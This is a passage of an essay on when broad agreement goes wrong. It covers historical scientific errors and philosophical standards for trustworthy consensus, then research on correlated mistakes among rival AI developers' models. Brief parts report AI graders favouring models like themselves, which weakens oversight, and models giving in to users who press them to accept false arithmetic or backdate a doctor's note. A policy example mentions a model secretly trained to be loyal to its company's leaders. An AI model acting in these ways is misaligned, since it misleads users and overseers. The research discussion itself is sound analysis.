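| Case | Approximate duration | Who broke the agreement | How | What pluralism did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenics | 1910s to 1930s for much of the science; up to the 1970s for the laws | Geneticists and doctors, then campaigners, patients and their lawyers | Studies of families and patients; reaction to Nazi crimes; lawsuits and new laws | Partly contained the harm; helped to correct the science, and the laws much later |
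| Human chromosome count | 1923 to 1956 | Tjio and Levan in Sweden | Better preparation of cells | Corrected the error |
| Peptic ulcers | At least 1954 to the mid-1990s | Warren and Marshall in Australia | A silver stain, cultures and clinical trials | Corrected the error |
| Continental drift | 1920s to late 1960s | Geophysicists in several countries | Magnetic records in rocks and on the sea floor | Kept support for drift alive outside the United States; corrected the error |
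| Interwar gold standard | 1925 to 1936 | Governments and central banks, some of them unwillingly | Leaving gold and seeing the results | Partly contained the harm; corrected the error |

Pluralism prevented none of these errors, but the table is weak evidence of how often pluralism works, because it includes only mistakes that spread and were later recognized. It omits errors that one university caught in a rival's work before anyone else adopted them, and errors that everybody still believes.

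In four of the cases, people could recognise the new evidence without first accepting the dissenters' theory. A cytologist who expected 48 chromosomes could count 46 on a clear slide, and a banker who feared inflation could see that British prices had not soared. Evidence could correct the scientific claims of eugenics in the same way, but not the belief that a state may decide who has children. This is one reason the Geneticists' Manifesto could reject so much of the old science and still call for genetic improvement.

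Many of those who broke the agreements came from outside the leading institutions or from another specialty, but insiders could do it too. Tjio and Levan were experienced cytologists, and the Bank of England was one of the gold standard's chief defenders when it suspended payments in gold. In both cases they could act because they needed nobody else's permission, though the Bank did not expect the result.

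Others took anywhere from months to decades to follow. Cytologists accepted the new chromosome count within months. The last major countries left the gold standard five years after Britain, and most American ulcer patients were still not getting antibiotics eleven years after Warren and Marshall's main study. Sweden and Virginia kept their sterilisation laws for almost forty years after Myerson's committee had dismissed much of the science behind them.

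The strength of the evidence explains some of these differences, but how much power the mistake's victims had may also matter. Unemployed workers could vote against governments that defended the gold standard, and, if Eichengreen and Temin are right, pressure from voters helped end it. People in state institutions had little political power, and many ulcer patients had no way of knowing that their doctors were treating the wrong cause.

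## How often broad scientific agreement turns out to be wrong

Eugenics, the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes and the other historical cases can't show how often broad agreement is wrong, because historians remember them for being mistakes. Five errors would be a 25% error rate if scientists had settled twenty questions, but only 0.025% if they had settled twenty thousand. Estimating the frequency requires counting all the agreements, including those that turned out to be right.

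In the Slate Star Codex post *How Common Are Science Failures?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander roughly estimated how often a whole scientific field goes wrong. He assumed that about fifty important fields had each had room for five major theories in the past century, which gives 250 chances for failure. He counted a failure only if it happened after 1900 and scientists had stubbornly resisted a correct view that was already well known. He could think of three: Freudian psychoanalysis, behaviourism in psychology, and Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that Stalin's government imposed on Soviet biologists. That is a failure rate of 1.2%, which he raised to 3.6% to allow for failures nobody has recognised yet.

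A commenter objected that two of the three came from a field Alexander knew particularly well. The rejection of continental drift arguably meets his criteria too, but he didn't list it. Since the 250 is also a guess, his estimate is only weak evidence that such failures are uncommon.

### Medical practices that fail when tested

Medicine has better data, because researchers run trials of treatments that doctors already use. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than a lesser treatment, which the paper calls a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

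Later surveys found lower rates. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019) identified 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices, or 24%. In cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 among 495, or 13%. The 2019 review also describes bevacizumab, a drug that cost $88,000 a year per patient. American regulators approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew that approval in 2011 because it had not helped patients live longer.

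None of these figures measures the share of all established practices that don't work. Trials are expensive, so researchers have more reason to test practices that someone already doubts, and nobody would run a trial that withheld insulin from diabetic children. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices. They doubt 100 of them, half of which are useless, and trust the other 900, of which 2% are useless. Researchers who test only the doubted ones will find that 50% fail, although 68 of the 1,000, or about 7%, are useless. Journal editors may add to the bias if they prefer surprising results. The 2019 survey also counted a practice as established if doctors used it at all outside trials, so some of the reversals probably never contradicted a consensus.

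Many medical practices have had little testing. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* (2026) cites a study by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive-care practices. Researchers had tried to repeat the original trial for only 66 of them, and for more than half of those 66, the results were inconsistent with the original.

Treatment guidelines provide a better sample, because they include recommendations that nobody doubts. Mark Neuman and colleagues tracked 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines through the next revision. The committees kept 495, downgraded or reversed 57, and omitted 67, according to Internal Medicine World Report. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they downgraded or reversed only 3.8% of the recommendations supported by several trials, while those based on expert opinion were the least likely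 to last. These rates cover only one revision, so they would not include errors that took longer to find.

| Sample | Size | Reversed or downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Articles testing established practices, one general journal | 363 | 40% |
| Trials of established practices, three general journals | 1,644 | 24% |
| Trials of established practices, cancer journals | 495 | 13% |
| Strongest recommendations in heart guidelines | 619 | 9% |
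| Those of the 619 that several trials supported | not given | 4% |

A common medical practice is not necessarily a well-tested one, because doctors may adopt a treatment that sounds plausible when they have nothing better. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* found that 14% of the recommendations in 76 recent heart guidelines rested on the strongest kind of evidence, and 46% on expert opinion. The claim that smoking causes cancer, by contrast, has support from studies of patients, experiments on animals and the chemistry of smoke, so a high reversal rate for medical practices is no reason to doubt that claim. Eugenic sterilisation was closer to an untested practice, since legislators adopted it on the advice of experts who had never shown that it would achieve its aim.

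### Whether past failures count against present theories

Philosophers have mostly argued about the well-tested claims. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan attacked the view that successful scientific theories are probably close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* sets out the argument from history that, because scientists have abandoned many successful theories as false, we should expect the same to happen to today's successful theories. Laudan's examples included caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought carried heat, and the ether, which they thought carried light.

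Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction. The selection objection applies here too, because Laudan's list of about a dozen theories was not a random sample. The argument also treats theories alike even if some have far more evidence behind them than others.

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a different argument, the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of, but this fails if nobody has thought of the true theory. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly overlooked theories that the evidence of their time supported equally well, and that today's scientists are probably doing the same. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes this as combining an argument from history with underdetermination, the idea that the same evidence can support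 more than one theory, and considers it a red herring. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, replied that it improves on Laudan's argument because it helps explain why science sometimes falls short.

If Stanford is right, pluralism has a serious limit, because competing institutions can't choose an answer that none of them has thought of. But his argument doesn't fit the historical cases very well, since the right answer was available in each one and most experts didn't take it seriously. Painter had considered 46 chromosomes, Freedberg and Barron had reported bacteria in the stomach, and Wegener had published his theory.

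The philosopher Peter Vickers is more optimistic. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that a claim will last as long as science does if it meets two conditions:

1. At least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact.
2. Those scientists form a large, international and diverse community.

Vickers maintains that no claim that met this standard has ever turned out to be false. He means narrower claims than Laudan's theories. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, he points out that "smoking causes cancer" would remain true even if scientists changed their minds about how smoking causes it. He adds that even Stanford accepts facts of this kind. The dispute is therefore partly about which claims are being discussed. For example, physicists could give up the ether and still keep their measurements of light.

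In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Alai examines Vickers's reasons for thinking that a 95% scientific consensus is reliable. Vickers's main reason is that science rewards criticism, so if doubt were still reasonable, more than 5% of scientists would express it. This is premise 3 of the argument for pluralism, that rivals gain by exposing one another's errors. But Vickers grants that scientists may also follow the crowd, and he ultimately relies on the historical record. Alai objects that this record is weaker support if social pressure alone can produce a 95% consensus.

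The strength of the record also depends on how many claims it contains. Vickers lists 30 examples. Even if they were a random sample of claims that met his standard, and all were true, the real failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. At that rate, a sample of 30 would still contain no failures 5% of the time (0.905³⁰). Vickers thinks there have been far more opportunities for a failure, but someone would have to count them to calculate a rate.

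### Vickers's standard and the historical cases

Branch (2024), in the review *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, reports that Vickers tested his standard on the belief that continents don't move and found that the belief met neither of the standard's two conditions. Anyone who read widely in the 1930s could have seen that it failed the first, agreement among the world's geologists, because du Toit and Holmes supported drift in print and German geologists were divided.

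Vickers advises people to look for debate at the relevant conferences. An American who did this might have been misled about continental drift. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* reports that the case against drift seemed closed in North America after a 1926 symposium. Requiring a consensus to be international therefore makes a difference.

The diversity condition is harder to defend. Nineteenth-century physicists agreed on claims that later physicists rejected, but Vickers doesn't count these cases against his standard because nearly all of those physicists were wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He says he can make his conditions strict because he claims only that they are sufficient, not that every true claim meets them. Branch accepts this reasoning but objects that Vickers never defines a diversity of perspectives, and that stricter conditions make the standard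 less interesting. Hindsight is also a danger, because if people can decide after an error that the community wasn't diverse enough, no error could count against the standard.

Vickers's standard has to be applied to each claim of eugenics separately. The claim that a single gene caused feeblemindedness failed the first condition by the mid-1920s, and broader hereditarianism, which Boas and others had publicly questioned, probably failed it too. These exclusions are principled, and they partly agree with Oreskes's view that scientists never had a consensus on eugenics. But the standard doesn't apply to the belief that a state may decide who has children, because that belief could never be a scientific fact, even though it had the broadest agreement.

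The chromosome count may be a harder test for Vickers than either of these cases. Dozens of studies in several countries had confirmed 48, and a survey of cytologists in 1950 might well have found that 95% called it a fact. Vickers could reply that too few people had studied human chromosomes, or that they weren't diverse enough, but it is hard to see why anyone would have said so at the time. Still, the case doesn't refute him, because no such survey was taken.

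Even now, a 95% consensus is difficult to measure. Vickers is trying to set up an institute to survey scientists, but Coda Story reports that a trial question about the colour of grass produced a philosophical argument and almost no useful data. The result also depends on who counts as an expert. In 1928, a survey of eugenics society members would have found much more support for eugenics than a survey of all biologists.

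### Signs of a trustworthy consensus

Boaz Miller proposes three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus. The people who agree must share standards of evidence, so that they mean the same thing when they accept a claim. Several different lines of evidence must seem to support the claim. The group must also be socially diverse, which makes a shared interest or prejudice less likely to explain the agreement. In a talk abstract on the University of Cambridge website, Vickers adds that scientists must reach their consensus through "bona fide scientific activity". That would rule out Lysenkoism, since Soviet geneticists who disagreed could lose their jobs or go to prison.

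Kuykendall reports that the warning signs in the five cases Oreskes examined included dissenting experts, poor evidence and a failure to consider available data. Oreskes also warns against insisting on one method. For example, researchers can't run a double-blind trial of flossing, because people know whether they are flossing, so the lack of such a trial is a poor reason to deny that it works.

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Oreskes explains that thermometers, tree rings, ice cores and coral reefs are good evidence of warming because they all indicate it and are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. She is more cautious about climate models. Thousands of runs predicted warming, but they amounted to far fewer independent predictions because, as she notes, they were variations on the same basic idea and could all be wrong if that idea was.

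People could have checked several of these signs at the time. By 1928, a reader with access to a university library could have found Jennings's and Morgan's criticisms of eugenics and seen how much of the evidence came from family histories collected by one office. But the same checks would have given false reassurance about the chromosome count. The Swedish researchers who found 46 in liver cells had put their project aside, so outsiders could not use their result. Someone looking for a second line of evidence in 1952 would have found that Hsu's new method also gave 48.

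Warning signs can also appear when the consensus is right. Oreskes notes that Harold Jeffreys and Gordon MacDonald, both respected geophysicists, rejected plate tectonics until they died, MacDonald in 2002. Anyone who distrusted every claim with an expert opponent would have to distrust plate tectonics. In *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, Oreskes criticises the philosopher Miriam Solomon for proposing a standard of proper consensus so strict that arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has ever met it.

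Oreskes also knew how her cases had turned out when she looked for warning signs in them. Finding the signs in those cases doesn't show how often sound claims have them. In a fairer test, people would score a mix of old claims for these signs without knowing which claims had held up.

### Moral claims

Most of these signs are unreliable for moral claims. In the 1920s, a supporter of eugenics could have said that socialists, liberals and conservatives had all concluded, for their own reasons, that the state should improve human heredity. The agreement would have looked politically diverse and supported by several lines of argument, but those arguments all assumed that the people affected didn't need a say.

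Those people were absent from the discussion, which was a useful sign. Anyone could have noticed their absence in 1928 without knowing any genetics, although it wouldn't have proved that sterilisation was wrong. Dissent was also visible, especially after the Pope's encyclical of 1930, but readers still had to decide whether the dissenters were right.

According to Branch, Vickers thinks strong consensus in philosophy is "vanishingly rare", at least for positive claims. Vickers told Bacevic, in *When is a Fact a Fact?*, that such consensus is uncommon even in the social sciences, because their claims tend to be more philosophically contested.

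It is also much harder to work out how often moral agreement is wrong. Scientists can now measure the movement of continents by satellite, but they have no comparable way to check whether a state may sterilise someone. People today count eugenics as a moral error because they judge it by their own values, and anyone who uses that standard will count earlier generations as wrong wherever they disagreed with the present.

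## Whether AI models from different developers make the same mistakes

Nobody surveyed cytologists in 1950 or geneticists in 1928, so historians can only estimate how far those experts agreed. Agreement among AI models is much easier to measure, because a researcher can put the same thousands of questions to every company's model and see whether the models get the same ones wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other companies develop them separately and compete for customers, so the developers are organisationally independent.

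### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second 349 models and 12,032 questions. Good models often agree because they are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

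| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong options per question | 3 | usually 9 |
| Same wrong answer if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random choice predicts | 97.5% | 100% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Accuracy made a bigger difference in the first. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for two average models. In the second collection, the figures are 45% and 40%. This may be partly because the questions that accurate models still miss have especially tempting wrong options. The answer key may also be wrong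 for some of these questions, in which case accurate models agree because they are right.

Google's Text Unicorn and a model from a company called Writer stood out because they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Like the newspapers that relied on one agency, the models may have had a common source that their ownership did not reveal.

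Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. They started from a standard formula that corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives each option. They too found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

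Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues also found that these graders favoured models that made mistakes like their own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Graders also favoured similar models from other families, and the preference remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

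*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found more extreme results on a specialised subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

### Forecasts, judges and auditors

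Several studies have tested this with forecasting instead of multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.82, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models are now old.

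These correlations probably exaggerate how much the models had in common. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters of the same event share its outcome, so a surprise gives both a large error in the same direction. Suppose 40% of events happen and two people pick probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.24 and the guesses 0.04, so the two people's errors would still have a correlation of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or 0.86. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

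Newer models also make some of the same mistakes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared four Claude models with two Qwen models on more than 2,000 events. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 for events before the models' training data ended and 0.62 for later ones, perhaps because models all make cautious guesses when the outcome isn't in their training data. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, also found that forecasts were highly correlated, but Grok 4's had the least in common with the others'. This made Grok 4 the hardest model to replace in a combined forecast, even though it was only third in accuracy.

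The effective number of a panel of AI judges is how many statistically independent opinions the panel is worth, and it can be estimated directly. Kohli found that nine models were worth about two. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models and still got about two, on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. However, the number depends on what the panel is for. The 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 independent people when measured by how well they reproduced the range of human opinion, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when measured by how varied their errors were.

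Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger models. They asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with reference answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small models two different sets of instructions. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A second panel consisted of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies. These models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the panel equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)). The correlation between models from different leading companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

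The estimate of 0.56 is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 0.68, because each of the three models made only about thirty mistakes in judging 400 pairs of responses. On a second set of questions, about safety, the models were right only 71% of the time, but the correlation was similar (0.60).

Fact-checking is a more practical test, because people might hope to catch one model's errors by having another company's model check its work. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model 300 claims with prepared evidence. In a separate procedure, some models quoted evidence for or against each claim, an auditor model decided what each quotation established, and a computer program computed the verdict. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the procedure's verdicts more accurate or more independent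 of the judge's mistakes. The study used models that anyone can download, not the leading commercial systems. All the models also read the same evidence, so a misleading passage could cause them to make the same mistake whichever auditor was used.

Comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen had calculated a rate of only about 2.3% from the correlations between pairs. Seventeen is a small number, so a few mistakes in the answer key would account for much of the difference. If the result holds, a low correlation between pairs gives little assurance that at least one model in a large group will get a difficult question right.

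### The dispute over the baseline

Models can also fail on the same questions simply because the questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this the basis of a serious objection to earlier measurements. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and Kim and colleagues'.)

Suppose two models have no fault in common, and each is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, their errors would have a correlation of 0.19 simply because some questions are harder than others. The errors of the health institutes that shared a faulty test had the same correlation.

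Jo and colleagues reanalysed the collections that Kim and colleagues had used, with slightly different sets of models. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method could also account for wrong options that test-takers in general tend to choose. Most of the apparent correlations then shrank greatly, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

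Jo and colleagues' second experiment undermines the conclusion suggested by this result, that the models had little in common beyond facing the same hard questions. The method uses no outside information about difficulty, so it counts a question as hard if most of the models get it wrong. If every model had learned the same false claim from the same website, all of them would miss a question about it, and the method would attribute this to difficulty.

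Shared bias is hardest to detect when every available model has it. To demonstrate the problem, Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone. These presumably share much of their design and training, yet they hardly seemed correlated after the adjustment for difficulty. As the researchers added other companies' models, some questions that had looked hard turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the correlation among those models reappeared. The same happened with 57 simpler programs that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these programs used the same statistical method.

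Jo and colleagues conclude that the first collection fits either explanation. They also prove that a sufficiently detailed account of the questions and models can make any pattern of answers look independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly assumed that votes are independent given everything about the problem. The shared mistakes still exist under either approach, which changes only how one explains them.

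Someone who trusts a claim because three models agree on it will be misled if all three are wrong, whatever the reason. But someone deciding whether to consult a fourth developer's model needs to know why the three were wrong. If the question is hard for anyone with the available evidence, the fourth model will probably get it wrong too. If the three models learned the mistake from the same bad source, a model trained on a different source might get it right. A survey of cytologists in 1950 would have made the human chromosome count look like a very hard question, although anyone with good slides and no expectation of 48 could have counted correctly.

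Later studies have tried to separate the two explanations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). For each pair of models, it used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted, typically by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. However, the study did not adjust for differences in question difficulty, which could explain part of the excess.

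Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, which they estimated from the small models' mistakes. The average correlation between the leading models' mistakes barely changed on one set of questions (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Using different models to estimate difficulty partly avoids the problem that Jo and colleagues identified. But the small models' mistakes had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' mistakes, so they were a poor measure of which questions were hard for the leading models, and the adjustment could not have lowered the correlation much.

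Another approach is to ask questions with no right answer, so that difficulty can't explain why models agree. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name, for example, a tree. They said "oak" 95% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. Naming an oak is not a mistake, but the agreement suggests that the models share leanings.

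The choice of baseline matters for longer answers too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. The original study had compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated requests. Any two poems about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, so much of the similarity came from answering the same request. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison.

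Studies of practical decisions also disagree about how serious the problem is. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of twenty firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). But every firm was filling the same job, so many applicants would have got no interviews even if the rankings had been perfect. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that it was rare for every model to reject the same person. They concluded that the models were similar but far from acting as a single model.

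### What rival developers have in common

Models from different developers share several causes of error, though researchers have not established how much each contributes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists three: developers train on overlapping public text, build on the same earlier models, and test against the same benchmarks.

Overlapping training text is the most obvious reason that models from different developers might make the same mistakes. If a mistake appears on thousands of web pages, every developer that collects text from the public web will probably collect it. Models can also pick up human biases this way. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models later did. The comparison covered only five topics, so it is only suggestive.

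Developers also use similar training methods. After a model has learned from text, most developers train it further to produce the kinds of responses that people or other models rate highly. This preference training may make models more alike if raters at different companies prefer the same kinds of answer. Hossain and colleagues tested one version of it on three small models, and the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is evidence against preference training as the only explanation for shared errors, but the experiment was much smaller than the training that leading developers do.

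Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can pass on mistakes along with abilities. Two companies that distil the same model can therefore end up with the same mistakes without dealing with each other. Developers can also build directly on a published model. In Kim and colleagues' second collection, two models with the same underlying architecture were about 8 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

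Shared benchmarks affect what developers notice. A company that loses points on a well-known test has a strong reason to fix the fault, but it and its rivals may never discover a fault that no benchmark covers. If a benchmark's answer key contains an error, competition for higher scores could even make the shared error worse by rewarding every company for training its model to give the wrong answer.

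People who move between companies may spread methods and assumptions, much as DiMaggio and Powell thought professional training does. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Such moves probably make the companies' models more similar, but none of these studies measured this effect.

### From multiple-choice tests to moral questions

The 60% figure can't be applied directly to moral or philosophical questions. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two models that are both wrong have only three answers to choose from, so they can agree by chance. The format can also create patterns in errors that have nothing to do with knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that part of the pattern in 24 models' errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model.

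When models can write any answer, their mistakes may differ more. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested models from five developers on 500 everyday calculations. The models tended to fail on the same problems, with correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65, but often in different ways. For example, one problem was to work out how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The answer is $53,892.27, but three models gave $53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45. A person who compared these answers would at least have known that something was wrong, which identical wrong answers would not have shown.

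A multiple-choice test can also hide failures that every model shares, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of difficult science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them, a much larger share than on the multiple-choice version. Such tests can therefore overstate or understate how often models fail together. They do show that separate ownership is not enough to make models' errors statistically independent, even on questions with clear answers.

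Moral questions have no agreed answers, so researchers can measure how often models agree but not whether they make the same mistakes. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked models and people to judge 500 short cases, for example by deciding whether an action was wrong or an excuse was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another 91.2% of the time on average, slightly more often than the human judges did (88.1%).

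The difference was much larger for the reasons judges gave. In one part of the study, each person or model that judged an action wrong chose one or more of ten principles to explain why, such as harm, justice or breaking a promise. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. The overlap averaged 0.69 for pairs of these models, 0.42 for pairs of people, and 0.35 for a model paired with a person. The models therefore explained their verdicts more similarly than people did, though a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached its verdict. Only five people took part, and a more varied group would probably have disagreed more.

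Models differ more when they have to choose between two values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 such choices and found that different companies' models consistently put different values first. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes another test in which Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of requests that would break a moral rule, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Some of these differences are deliberate. For example, Anthropic's published principles say that Claude should be more honest than people usually expect of one another.

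How models respond to pressure also depends partly on who made them. In Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a user pressed models to accept that 5 × 9 = 54 or to help backdate a doctor's note. Newer models gave in less often regardless of developer, but the way they refused differed by developer. Anthropic's models tended to acknowledge the user's feelings and offer an alternative, while Google's often cited their own nature or rules.

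Differences like these do not rule out a shared moral error. Davenport and Pearson differed over how to identify people who should not have children, and neither asked whether the state should stop them. Models could likewise rank honesty and helpfulness differently but all overlook the same group's interests. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers' models gave different weights to values such as loyalty and fairness, but most gave more weight than the average American to values associated with liberals, and less to those associated with conservatives. More capable models were further from the American average. This is evidence of a common leaning, though the study used few questions, and only a moral argument could show that the leaning was an error.

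Agreement on political questions can be just as hard to interpret. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a comparison of five developers' models on ten divisive statements. Several were claims of fact, including that the Earth is 6,000 years old. Models that all reject that claim are right, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether they would share a mistaken moral view.

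Models may also mislead people about how much disagreement there is. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, had models answer as particular philosophers would and compared the results with a large survey of real philosophers. The models understated how much the philosophers disagreed, partly because they gave specialists in the same field similar views. Someone who asked several companies' models what philosophers think could therefore wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

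## Whether competing AI developers protect against shared philosophical error

If models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes, competition between the companies may do little to prevent a moral error. Several writers still argue that having many developers, or many kinds of model, is safer than having one. They expect different benefits, some of which have little to do with shared error.

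### The case for many AI systems

The broadest argument compares two futures. In one, trustworthy people build a single, extremely powerful AI system, and everyone's safety depends on its design. In the other, almost everyone can use powerful systems from many sources, and each system limits what the others can do. Supporters of the second future point out that plural societies have lasted well, and that some of the worst twentieth-century catastrophes happened where one person or group had too much power. This is a good reason to fear concentrated power, but it doesn't show that plural societies avoid shared mistakes, since more than half of the American states passed eugenic sterilisation laws without a dictator.

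Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a proposal for Western governments to merge companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that rival projects have the expertise to recognise one another's malpractice and a reason to expose it. For example, they might notice that a competitor had secretly trained its model to be loyal to the company's leaders. Although competition can also make developers hurry and neglect safety, Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do harm by concentrating power. But everyone would recognise a secret loyalty as wrong once they knew about it, which isn't true of a moral error that everyone shares.

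Lehrer (2025) argues in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* that if all AI systems have the same assumptions, one flaw could spread through billions of them, whereas systems with different values would act as firebreaks. He therefore opposes any single compulsory code of AI ethics. But a firebreak works only if the systems differ on the point in question, and Lehrer's evidence that they do is mainly that companies have different designs and philosophies.

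Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, reject the idea that there is one correct ethics for AI to learn. Their paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, criticises what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. They see no sign of such agreement, so instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?" Communities would adapt AI systems to their own norms, and users, companies and regulators would share authority over how the systems behave. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), contrasts this approach with training one AI to represent many views. *Positive Alignment*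 (2026) also favours many centres of authority, partly to prevent uniformity.

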